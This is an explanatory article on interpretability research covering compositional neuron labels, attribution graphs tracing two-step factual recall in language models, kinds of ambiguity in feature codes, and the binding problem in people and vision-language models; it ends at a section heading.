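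An earlier method called Network Dissection gave each neuron one concept, which produced an average score of 0.059. Allowing up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. For neuron 106, the best single label was "bullring", with a score of about 0.05. Three concepts raised the score to 0.12, and ten raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula covers many kinds of sports fields but excludes football fields. Longer formulas also distinguished neurons that had the same single label. Fifteen neurons were labeled "pool table", but when up to ten concepts were allowed, no two neurons had the same formula.

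Even 0.099 is a low score. If a formula marks as many pixels as the neuron does, a score of 0.099 means that they share only 18 per cent of their pixels. A formula that covers 5 per cent of all pixels, including every one the neuron marks, would also score just 0.1. So a low score may come from a formula that misses most of the neuron's activity or from one that is much too broad. Some of the improvement with length is automatic, because a limit of ten concepts still allows every shorter formula.

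Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons alongside their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 69 per cent had learnt a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. In most of the meaningful cases, the concepts in the formula were plainly related, such as several kinds of tower. Ten neurons had learnt a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

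In another 28 cases, the formula listed things with no obvious connection except in how they look, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas concluded that this neuron detects vertical rails, for which their list had no label. The neuron probably detects something simpler than a cradle, a bus or a fire escape, and the formula is just the closest description that the available labels allow. A formula can therefore fit a neuron well even if the network doesn't build that neuron by combining detectors for the concepts in the formula.

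### Copy-paste images

Mu and Andreas could still use the formulas to predict which edits to a picture would fool the classifier. The neurons they studied feed directly into the scores for the scene classes, so the weights show which classes each neuron supports. The neuron for water that isn't blue supports "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the answer changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks trained on the same photographs. Another neuron supports "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but only in the original network. A small pasted piece left the answer unchanged, and some edits worked less reliably than others.

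They had similar success with a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the answer towards contradiction. Given a first sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the second sentence was changed to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the right answer was "neither", but the network answered "contradiction".

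The better a formula fitted a neuron in this second network, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated the neuron (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the task, since a simple rule about which words occur is too crude to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

The igloo test is better evidence than a good score on the original images, which are unlikely to include corridors with igloos, because it shows that the formula predicts the effect of a new combination. But editing the image changes the activations of many neurons at once, and the test doesn't show how the network computes "igloo" or whether it has a separate detector for it. Mu and Andreas themselves warned against relying too heavily on the formulas as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

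### Better searches for formulas

Until recently, nobody knew how often the beam search missed the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed the first algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula, and it takes about as long as a beam search. They found that when concepts overlap in the images, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best ones.

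Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards concepts that score poorly alone. Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels, and two broad concepts each cover 10,000 pixels, with exactly those 100 in common. Joining them with AND describes the neuron perfectly, but each alone scores only 0.01. If ten other concepts score 0.02, the beam search discards both broad concepts and never tries the pair. La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm instead estimates the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula only if that limit is too low to matter.

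"Best" here means best among the formulas the algorithm can build. Like earlier work, it uses each concept once and adds concepts one at a time to the end of the formula. That excludes "(black AND circle) OR (white AND triangle)", the grouping that a single threshold neuron could not pick out from separate colour and shape features. A permitted formula ends by joining a single concept to the rest, but none of these four concepts can come last, because none is enough by itself, none occurs in both cases, and none is absent from both.

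La Rosa and Gilpin also list extensions by other researchers. Some add spatial relations, which a formula for the car detector would need, and others use hierarchies of concepts. Another describes lower ranges of a neuron's activation as well as its peaks. These changes can make a formula describe more accurately when a neuron is active, but none of them involve examining the neuron's inputs.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

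A language model may assemble an answer from facts that never appear in the text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

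The neurons in Haiku are mostly polysemantic, so the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons from their inputs, rather than to reproduce its own input. For a given text, the researchers calculated how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the next word, which gave them an attribution graph. They then removed the weakest contributions and sorted the remaining latents by hand into groups with related meanings.

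In the graph for the Dallas sentence, latents for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate a group for "Texas". Each latent in this group represents something more specific about Texas, and they represent the general concept only together. Latents for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "Austin", directly and through another group, "say Austin".

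The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Haiku, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They chose the groups of latents before measuring any effects. In one set of interventions, they set a group to −2 times its normal activation. In another, they did this to the "Texas" group while activating latents found with a similar sentence about another place, such as a sentence about Oakland to find the latents for California. The table gives results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

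| Change to the model | What it predicts next |
|---|---|
| None | Austin, 98% |
| Inhibit "state" | Austin, 91% |
| Inhibit "Dallas" | Albany, 34%; Sacramento, 33% |
| Inhibit "Texas" | Nothing above 11%; Austin, 6% |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | Texas, 76%; Austin, 1% |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Sacramento, 97% |
| Replace "Texas" with "Georgia" | Atlanta, 78% |
| Replace "Texas" with "British Columbia" | Victoria, 92% |
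| Replace "Texas" with "China" | Beijing, 66% |
| Replace "Texas" with "Byzantine Empire" | Constantinople, 93% |

Suppressing "Dallas" makes the model name the capital of the wrong state, while its answer is still related to Texas but no longer the capital if "say a capital" is suppressed instead. Each group supplies a separate part of the answer, and "Austin" is likely only when both are active, much like a conjunction. A setting of −2 exaggerates this somewhat, because it pushes the model away from Texas rather than just removing the information.

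The replacements are more convincing. Haiku is unlikely to have memorised a link between Dallas and Constantinople, so that answer must have come through the group that the researchers replaced. However, they had to activate the new latents at 8 times their normal strength for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, compared with 2 times for the two US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that places other than US states may fit less naturally into this circuit.

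Attribution graphs have serious gaps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with transcoders in place of its neurons gives the same output as the original only about half the time. The graphs add error terms to make up the difference, but nobody can interpret these terms. The graphs also take as given the attention patterns that determine what information moves from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the texts they tried. They present the Dallas case as proof that such a mechanism exists, without claiming it is typical.

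Later work makes it less likely that the Dallas result was a lucky example. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, reproduced it in Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model from Google. To replace "Texas" with "California", they had to make large changes, setting the Texas latents to −4 times their normal activation and the California latents to 10 times. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent, while "Sacramento" rose to 30 per cent. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried 100 such questions on the same model, half about US states and half about countries. A language model sorted the latents into groups and found a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Setting these groups to zero, a gentler change than using a negative value, made the correct answer less likely. Doubling them made it more likely, even on questions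 that Gemma had been getting wrong.

Researchers can also find the intermediate step without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers the same kind of question using its ordinary neurons. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by changing those neurons' activations. Because they studied the model's own neurons rather than an approximation, approximation errors could not mislead them.

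### Shortcuts

The attribution graph for Dallas also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which bypasses "Texas". Training could well produce this link, because the two cities often appear in the same texts and a direct connection helps predict the next word even if the model can also get there in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku uses both routes. The direct influences on InceptionV1's dog-head detectors are similar. A detector can depend partly on its constituents and partly on a direct route, so researchers need to measure how much each contributes.

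Arora and colleagues use two measures that help with this. Both start from a number m for how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Let m(all) be its value for the whole model and m(none) its value when every unit is fixed at its average activation, so that it carries no information about the particular input. To test a proposed circuit, the researchers fix either everything outside it or the circuit itself in the same way:

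faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything fixed and 4.6 with only the circuit working. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the circuit seems to explain the answer. But if m is still 3 when the circuit is fixed and the rest of the model works normally, completeness is 0.5. This means another route can supply half of the preference, which a test of faithfulness alone would miss. Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons on a simpler task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject.

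The published interventions show only roughly how much the shortcut contributes on the Dallas question. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "Texas", the "say Austin" group kept about 21 per cent of its normal activation. The direct link from "Dallas" could account for this, but so could the "say a capital" group, which was still active. The graphs can also omit an intermediate step that the model uses. Patel and colleagues' method found no intermediate group for three questions. For two of them, the graph contained suitable latents, but the language model that did the grouping failed to group them. For the third, the simplified graph contained none, either because the model being studied took a shortcut or because the researchers' pruning removed a weak step.

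## Four ways in which a combination can be ambiguous

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas with a group of latents, each of which stands for something more specific about the state. The LessWrong post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* proposes that models represent many concepts in much the same way. It compares neurons to a palette of primary ideas, which a model mixes to represent many more secondary ones. The Golden Gate Bridge might be a mixture of "suspension bridge", "in San Francisco", "orange" and "steel structure", and klezmer a mixture of "traditional music", "Jewish" and something like "clarinet". On this view, many neurons that researchers call polysemantic have one coherent meaning, and seem to have several only because they take part in many mixtures. Similarly, the English word "gate" might seem to have several meanings to people whose language has separate words for pedestrian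 gates and vehicle gates.

The post's evidence is informal. It comes from looking through neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Most of those examined were abstract but unified, such as a neuron for the closing remarks of sales emails. One responded to both erotic stories and cooking instructions, but even these have pleasure in common, as well as the word "cream". People can find a common theme in almost any two topics, though, so finding one is weak evidence that a neuron represents a single concept. In Bricken and colleagues' small language model, one neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, and it is hard to see what unites them. The palette probably describes some neurons well and others poorly.

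If concepts are combinations of features, two concepts may have the same combination. The Golden Gate Bridge and the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon are both steel suspension bridges painted the same shade, International Orange. A network whose only features for bridges are "orange-red", "steel" and "suspension bridge" represents the two bridges identically.

### Measuring ambiguity

A code is ambiguous when two different concepts or scenes produce the same active features. The degree of ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the concept, C, that remains for a reader who knows the features, F. Information theorists call this quantity conditional entropy:

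H(C|F) = −Σ p(c, f) log₂ p(c|f)

The sum covers every concept c and every pattern of features f. p(c, f) is the probability that the concept and the pattern occur together, and p(c|f) is the probability of the concept given the pattern. H(C|F) is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If every pattern fits only one concept, H(C|F) is zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that an orange-red steel suspension bridge is the Golden Gate with a probability of 0.8 and the 25 de Abril Bridge with a probability of 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is

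−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

This number depends on the inputs as well as the code. In a guidebook to Lisbon, where perhaps 2 per cent of such bridges are the Golden Gate, the same three features leave only 0.14 bits of uncertainty. There can still be a consistent error when the average is this low. Someone who always answers "25 de Abril" would be right 98 per cent of the time but would get every picture of the Golden Gate wrong.

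### Features that are too coarse

The two bridges are indistinguishable in this code because every listed feature is true of both. One can test for this kind of ambiguity by describing a thing completely and correctly with the available features and checking whether the description also fits something else.

An extra feature removes this ambiguity if it distinguishes the two concepts. "In San Francisco" is true of only one of the bridges, so adding it reduces the uncertainty to zero. "Carries a railway" would work equally well, since trains cross only the bridge in Lisbon. But "charges a toll in one direction only" is true of both bridges, so adding it would leave all 0.72 bits of uncertainty. More specific features also cause fewer false alarms, but a network can reuse them less.

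Many features distinguish concepts only partly. Suppose that 80 per cent of a set of photographs show the Golden Gate and the rest show the 25 de Abril Bridge, so the uncertainty about which bridge a photograph shows is 0.72 bits. Fog appears in 60 per cent of the Golden Gate photographs and 10 per cent of the others. A foggy photograph then has a 0.96 probability of showing the Golden Gate, and the uncertainty falls to 0.24 bits. Without fog, the probability is 0.64, and the uncertainty rises to 0.94 bits. Half of all the photographs are foggy, so the average uncertainty is 0.59 bits. An extra feature can therefore make a reader less certain about a particular photograph, although it never increases the average uncertainty.

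Philosophers of language use "ambiguity" more narrowly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), someone with three sisters says they will visit "one of my sisters". Philosophers call this phrase general rather than ambiguous, because it has one clear meaning and only leaves out which sister. It is ambiguous by the definition used here, because a detector that has to identify the sister has the same problem as one that has to choose between two meanings.

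### Features that could belong to either object

If a code has only separate features for colours and shapes, a red square next to a blue circle activates the same four features as a red circle next to a blue square. These features are enough to identify any one of the objects alone, and the ambiguity appears only when two of them are in view. We can test for it by showing a network each object alone, then both together, and then both with their colours exchanged. If the network represents the single objects differently but the two pairs identically, it has lost the information about which colour belongs to which shape.

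Thorpe's code with four neurons for colours and four for shapes shows how much uncertainty this causes. The 16 coloured shapes form 120 pairs. In 48 of them, the objects share a colour or a shape, and someone who knows that there are two objects can work out what they are. The other 72 pairs come in 36 sets of two that activate the same neurons, and each set leaves one bit of uncertainty. If all pairs are equally likely, H(C|F) is 72/120, or 0.6 bits. The uncertainty grows quickly with the number of objects. Three colours and three shapes can go together in six ways, which leaves 2.6 bits, and four of each in 24 ways, which leaves 4.6 bits.

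Adding another general feature increases the ambiguity. If one object is striped and the other plain, and the network also represents texture separately, there are four ways to divide the colours, shapes and textures between the two objects, so the uncertainty doubles from one bit to two. A conjunctive feature such as "red square" helps because it records which colour goes with which shape. Experiments have found that both people and trained vision models make mistakes about which features belong to the same object.

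### Unstated relations

Aristotle noticed that words with only one meaning each can have several in combination. His example was "knowing letters", which could mean either that the letters know something or that someone knows them. Compound nouns often have the same problem. *Semantic Relation Priming Is Not Constituent-Specific* points out that a "dog scarf" might be a scarf for a dog to wear or a scarf with a picture of a dog on it. The phrase leaves out the relation between the dog and the scarf, although the constituents and their order are clear and English grammar makes it clear that the whole thing is a scarf.

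In *Multiple Routes to Conceptual Combination*, Ciapparelli shows how irregular these relations can be, starting from David Hume's example of a golden mountain. The mountain is presumably made of gold, but a golden eagle is only gold in colour, and a golden age is neither. A "gold digger" may dig for gold or look for a rich partner, and miners complaining about their equipment could use the term for a tool. Even when the relation is clear, the whole may have typical properties that the parts lack. For example, empty stores typically lose money, but stores in general don't, and neither do empty things. The "pet fish" argument about compositionality relies on a similar observation.

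Ciapparelli describes two related theories, CARIN and RICE, in which people split a compound into its constituents and choose the most plausible relation between them, such as FOR, HAS or MADE OF. Psychologists can measure a compound's ambiguity by applying the entropy formula to the relations that readers choose. If 80 per cent of readers thought that a dog scarf was for a dog and 20 per cent thought that it had a dog on it, its entropy would be 0.72 bits, as with the bridges. In such experiments, readers disagree more about new compounds than about familiar ones, and less when they see the compound in a sentence.

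Readers also use what they know about the individual words. Chen, Poeppel and Zuanazzi (2023), in *A Dataset of 108 Novel Noun-Noun Compound Words*, gave 58 English speakers 205 new compounds, such as "doctor charity", and asked whether each meant, for example, a charity that focuses on doctors or one that doctors manage. They had estimated how often each noun refers to the one acting in a sentence rather than the one acted upon. For most of the nouns they kept, readers tended to choose "managed by" when the first noun usually acts, like "doctor", and "focuses on" when it usually doesn't, like "coffee". The 108 compounds in the final dataset are split evenly between the two readings, but Chen and colleagues selected nouns that showed this pattern, so the dataset doesn't show how predictable compounds are in general. In a second experiment, 68 people took longer to choose a meaning for compounds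 like "doctor charity". Chen and colleagues suggest that people first take the charity to be the one acting and then have to revise that reading.

Ciapparelli, Zarbo and Marelli (2025), in *Conceptual Combination in Large Language Models*, tested whether two language models, BERT-base and Llama-2-13b, represent the relation between the words in a compound. They replaced compounds such as "snowman" with paraphrases such as "man made of snow" and measured how much the models' representations changed. The change was smaller for paraphrases that people found more plausible, which suggests that the models represent something about the relation. The effect was much weaker for new compounds, where older models based on patterns of word use did better.

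A representation can also reflect several readings at once. In *Patterns in CAOSS*, Günther and Marelli (2022) used vectors for compounds such as "wood brush" to predict how people's interpretations would vary, for example between a brush for wood and a brush made of wood. A linear regression consistently did better than random baselines, even for new compounds. So a vector can contain information about how likely each reading is, but this doesn't show which one a particular speaker meant.

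Studies that ask language models what compounds mean have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* reports serious limitations when models had to apply a familiar relation to a new compound. But in *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?*, OpenAI's GPT-4o interpreted invented German compounds very well and tended to prefer the relation typical of the second noun. ("Glasanwalt" would be "glass lawyer" in English.) Both studies tested models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Also, a good answer shows only that a model can work out a plausible relation when asked, which it might do without including the relation in its representation of the compound.

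An extra feature for the relation, such as "made of", resolves the ambiguity of a single compound but may not be enough for two. If "a wood brush in a steel box" activates features for the four nouns and for "made of" and "for", the brush could be for wood and the box made of steel, or the brush could be made of wood and the box for steel. The network then has the same assignment problem as before, because it has to record which relation belongs to which compound.

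### Overlapping directions

Coarse features, lost assignments and unstated relations cause ambiguity even if every detector is accurate. When feature directions overlap, the detectors make mistakes. Suppose the directions of two features have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the first feature is active at strength 2 while the second is absent. The detector for the second feature takes the inner product with that feature's direction and computes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it fires if its threshold is 0.5. Anyone who can see only which detectors are firing will conclude that both features are present.

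The same overlap is harmless if the first feature is weaker than about 1.67, because the reading then stays below 0.5. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) notes that spurious activations become more likely as the inner product of two directions becomes more positive. A negative overlap can make a detector miss a feature that is present. With a cosine of −0.3, the first feature at strength 2 lowers the second detector's reading by 0.6, so if the second feature is present at strength 1, its detector reads only 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold.

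Many small overlaps can add up to a large one. As Li and colleagues explain, when k features are active in d dimensions, the typical interference on another detector is about √(k/d). With 20 features active at strength 1 in 500 dimensions, that is 0.2. If the interference follows a bell curve, it exceeds a threshold of 0.5 about 0.6 per cent of the time, so a model with 10,000 absent features would have about 62 spurious activations at any moment. With 2,000 dimensions, the typical interference falls to 0.1, and the expected number of spurious activations falls to about 0.003.

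More dimensions, fewer active features, or better detector weights can reduce this kind of ambiguity. Adding a feature doesn't resolve it, because the new feature adds another direction to the same space and interferes with the other detectors whenever it is active.

A model might also suppress small interference before it affects later layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tested this by perturbing models' activations and fitting an exponent, p, to their responses. If p is 2, the model doesn't favour feature directions over others. The larger p is, the more the response depends on the most strongly perturbed feature, so small interference on other features matters less. The fitted value was about 2.3, which points to some correction. The true value may be higher, because the researchers did not know the exact feature directions. When they used directions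 with a cosine of about 0.8 to the correct ones, the fitted exponent fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6.

One test for overlap is to strengthen one feature while keeping everything else fixed. The two directions overlap if another detector's reading rises in proportion, but stops rising when its weights are set at right angles to the first feature's direction. When directions overlap, the activations for the two scenes usually differ, but the detector fails to separate them. Changing the weights would not help with the two bridges, because their activations are identical.

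A mistake by an SAE latent is weaker evidence of overlap. Shi and colleagues give an example of "absorption", in which the latent for a general feature stays inactive when a more specific feature is present. Absorption can occur even if the two features' directions are at right angles, because the SAE's sparsity penalty favours using one latent instead of two.

Overlap might also contribute to lost assignments. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) hypothesizes that a vision-language model may confuse a red circle with a green square if the same neuron fires for both "red" and "square". But removing the overlap would not solve the assignment problem, which arises even when all directions are at right angles.

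### Vagueness, polysemy and polysemantic neurons

A vague term has borderline cases. For example, as the paint on the Golden Gate fades, there may be no exact point at which the bridge stops being orange-red. The ambiguity between the two bridges doesn't depend on this vagueness. Both are clearly orange-red when freshly painted, so giving "orange-red" a sharper boundary wouldn't help to tell them apart.

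Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, defines polysemy as a word having more than one sense. Many linguists add that the senses must be related, as those of "in" are in "in a car" and "in trouble". A network can represent a polysemous word unambiguously if the context makes the sense clear. For example, people who read "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam" take the crane to be a machine, because birds don't lift steel beams (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

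A polysemantic neuron can also be part of an unambiguous code. In the earlier code with six neurons, each colour neuron is active for three colours, but together they identify the colour of a single object. A combination can be ambiguous even if each of its neurons has a single meaning. If "orange-red", "steel" and "suspension bridge" each had their own neuron, the combination would still fit two bridges. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* found that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident, even in a network with more than enough neurons for its features.

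A neuron that responds to a word with several meanings can look like one that combines unrelated concepts. If a neuron fires for "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers, it may just be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity in nine language models on sentences containing 407 such words. In every model, activity was more similar for the same word with two different meanings than for two different words with the same meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. In GPT-2, the difference shrank in later layers, as one would expect if the model gradually determines the meaning from context.

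Ait Hou and Hwa found the same pattern in SAEs. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents that were active for these words responded about equally to both senses. For GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many latents gave almost the same result, so adding latents did not separate the senses. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that such latents do have a single meaning, which is the form of the word. One of their examples doesn't fit this explanation very well. The latent responds to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can't identify any one of those words. A latent that responds about equally to two senses of a word may therefore be detecting something much more general than the word.

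## Which feature belongs to which object

A code that only adds up separate colour and shape features represents a red square next to a blue circle in the same way as a blue square next to a red circle. If r, b, s and c are the directions for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", then

(r + s) + (b + c) = (b + s) + (r + c).

Psychologists and neuroscientists call the task of keeping track of which features go together the binding problem.

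Conjunctive features make the two scenes distinguishable. Suppose each coloured shape also adds a small component of its own, such as e(red square). The activations for the two scenes then differ by

e(red square) + e(blue circle) − e(blue square) − e(red circle).

A later layer still has to use this difference, so a network can get the pairing wrong either because its activations don't contain information about the pairing or because later layers don't use that information. Training the later layers further could fix only the second problem.

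### Rosenblatt's four neurons

Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, described the problem in 1961. In his example, one neuron responds to a triangle anywhere in view, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron that should detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. This works when only one object is in view. But a triangle in the upper half and a square in the lower half together activate all four neurons, so the output neuron fires when it shouldn't.

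In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace the debate from Rosenblatt through Milner in 1974 to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. Von der Malsburg, who coined the term "superposition catastrophe", also explained why useful features tend to cause the problem. In *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, he points out that the "square" neuron generalises because it responds to a square in any position. If each feature is independent of position in this way, the features together no longer show which shape is where.

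Von der Malsburg argues that a network cannot have a neuron for every combination, such as "square in the upper half", because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. He adds that ambiguity about which feature belongs to which object affects learning as well as recognition. Many models of learning in the brain strengthen the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. When a red square and a blue circle are in view, these models link "red" to "circle" as strongly as to "square", and they need many more scenes to unlearn the false link.

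Von der Malsburg proposed that neurons for the same object fire together and neurons for different objects fire at different moments. This timing scheme needs no extra neurons, but each object's group of neurons has to fire in turn, and he conceded that only a few groups can do so within a normal reaction time.

### Illusory conjunctions in people

People also pair features wrongly when they see a scene too briefly. In 1982 the psychologists Treisman and Schmidt showed participants a row of three coloured letters between black digits for a fraction of a second. In one version, participants first reported the digits, which kept their attention off the letters, and then said whether a particular coloured letter had been there. Someone who has seen a green X and a red O may report a red X, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction.

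A participant who reports the wrong colour for a letter may have misperceived the colour rather than swapped it with another letter's. To distinguish these possibilities, Treisman and Schmidt compared two kinds of error. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory Conjunctions*, define a conjunction error as joining features from different items, and a feature error as reporting a feature that was not in the display. Suppose there are five possible colours and the three letters have different ones. If someone misperceives the colour of the X and picks one of the four wrong colours at random, they will pick another letter's colour half of the time. Random misperception would produce as many conjunction errors as feature errors. Treisman and Schmidt found more conjunction errors, so the participants often had the right colours but attached them to the wrong letters.

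This doesn't settle whether people really see a red X. They might remember that red was in the display, forget where, and guess. The role of attention is also disputed. Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people must attend to one item at a time to join its features correctly, but Navon and Ehrlich questioned whether inattention matters as much as this theory implies. Treisman and Schmidt found that the distance between letters made no difference, whereas a later, similar experiment found slightly more exchanges between letters that were close together.

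### Concept vectors for coloured shapes

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, each representing one region, and a language model processes these vectors along with the words of the question. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These models have published weights and are small by current standards. Each turns a test image into 256 vectors, each containing between 3,584 and 4,096 numbers.

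The researchers made a "concept vector" for every combination of six colours and six shapes, 36 in all. For "red square", they generated images with a single red square in 81 different positions, averaged the vectors for the regions that contained it, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1. To check that the model uses this direction, they tried to change what it reported by swapping one concept vector for another. If h is the vector for a region, the swap from concept A to concept B is

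h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B.

For example, if h extends 3 units along the "red square" direction, the swap removes those 3 units and adds 3 units along the "blue triangle" direction. The swap leaves a region unchanged if it has no "red square" component, whereas many steering methods add a fixed amount of the new direction to every region.

The swap counted as a success only if the model then answered that the image contained a blue triangle and no red square, and still answered correctly about a third object. The researchers used only images on which the model had answered correctly before the swap. They also made vectors for the six colours alone and tested them on 60 photographs, for example by making Qwen describe a red rose as blue. The table gives results from Savietto and colleagues, and its last two rows come from a search task.

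| Measure | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour swaps that succeeded in photographs | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Coloured-shape swaps that succeeded in synthetic images | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Correlation of accuracy with similarity, target present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Correlation of accuracy with similarity, target absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

The colour vectors came from flat synthetic shapes in a single shade of each colour, so their success in photographs is good evidence that they capture what these models treat as "red" or "blue". Shapes transferred much less well, perhaps because a round pool has little in common with a drawing of a circle. The same kind of swap changed a photographed object's reported shape in only 26 per cent of attempts for Gemma, 20 per cent for Qwen and 1 per cent for InternVL.

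Savietto and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect each coloured shape, and the probes were correct on 98 to 99.9 per cent of new images. But swaps along the probes' directions succeeded in at most 2 per cent of attempts. A probe for red squares only has to separate images that contain them from images that don't, and it can do this along a direction that hardly affects the model's answers.

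The researchers then compared the 36 vectors with one another. Two objects that share a colour or a shape have more similar vectors than two that share neither, and it makes little difference which colour or shape they share. We would expect this if each vector is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If all the colour and shape vectors were at right angles, "red square" and "red circle" would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and "red square" and "blue circle" would have a similarity of 0.

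These sums cause the binding problem, but it doesn't arise immediately in these models. A red square and a blue circle in different parts of an image affect different vectors in the list, which keeps the two objects separate. The language model has to preserve this separation when it gathers information from all 256 vectors to answer a question.

### Misses and false alarms

Savietto and colleagues tested this with a search task. They generated 4,752 images of coloured shapes and asked questions such as "Is there a purple heart in the image?" Half of the images contained the target, along with 2 to 40 other objects, called distractors. In some images, no distractor shared a feature with the target. In others, some or all of the distractors shared exactly one, as a purple star or a blue heart does with a purple heart.

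For each image, the researchers found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. They then grouped the images by this similarity and calculated the accuracy in each group. In all three models, accuracy fell as similarity rose. The models more often missed targets that were present and reported targets that were absent. When a model reports a purple heart in an image of purple stars and blue hearts, the error resembles the illusory conjunctions that people report.

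It may seem odd that similar distractors cause both errors. If they simply raised the reading of a "purple heart" detector, they would cause false alarms but make misses rarer. They can cause both if the model pools information from many objects. Suppose it gives each object a weight equal to how well it matches "purple heart", and then takes the weighted average of the matches. A purple heart matches at 1, an object with one of the two features at 0.5, and any other object at 0. If the distractors share nothing with the target, the average is 1 with a purple heart in the image and 0 without one. But with a purple heart and 19 objects that each share one feature, it is

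(1 × 1 + 19 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 5.75/10.5 ≈ 0.55.

With 20 such objects and no purple heart, it is 0.5. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.05, so even slight noise will push some images with a purple heart below the threshold and some images without one above it.

This is only an illustration, since Savietto and colleagues studied what the vectors look like and did not trace how the models compute their answers. A model that used only the best match in the image would make false alarms, but similar distractors could not make it miss a purple heart. The misses therefore suggest that the models combine evidence from several objects.

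The correlations in the table don't establish that overlap between vectors causes the errors. Each vector is close to the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, so a distractor has a similar vector to the target mainly because they share a feature. Any model that sometimes mixes up which features go together would do worse with such distractors, whatever the angles between its vectors. The correlations are also between averages over groups of images, which remove most of the variation between individual images, so a correlation of −0.97 is compatible with a much weaker relation for single images.

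The swaps show that the concept vectors affect what a model reports, but not whether greater similarity between vectors causes more errors, because the researchers did not make two vectors more or less similar and measure the change in errors. Comparing the models doesn't help much either, because their representations of colour are almost the same. The similarities between hues in one model correlate with those in another at 0.93 to 0.98, so there was no model with clearly less overlap in which to look for fewer errors.

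Another task separates the vectors from the features a little better. The researchers made concept vectors for 100 hues and asked the models which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest in colour to another square. A model was more confident when one square stood out as the most similar. Similarity between concept vectors predicted this confidence better than distance on the colour wheel, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. But it was hardly better at predicting which square the model chose, as both measures were right about 70 per cent of the time.

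### CLIP and the swapped caption

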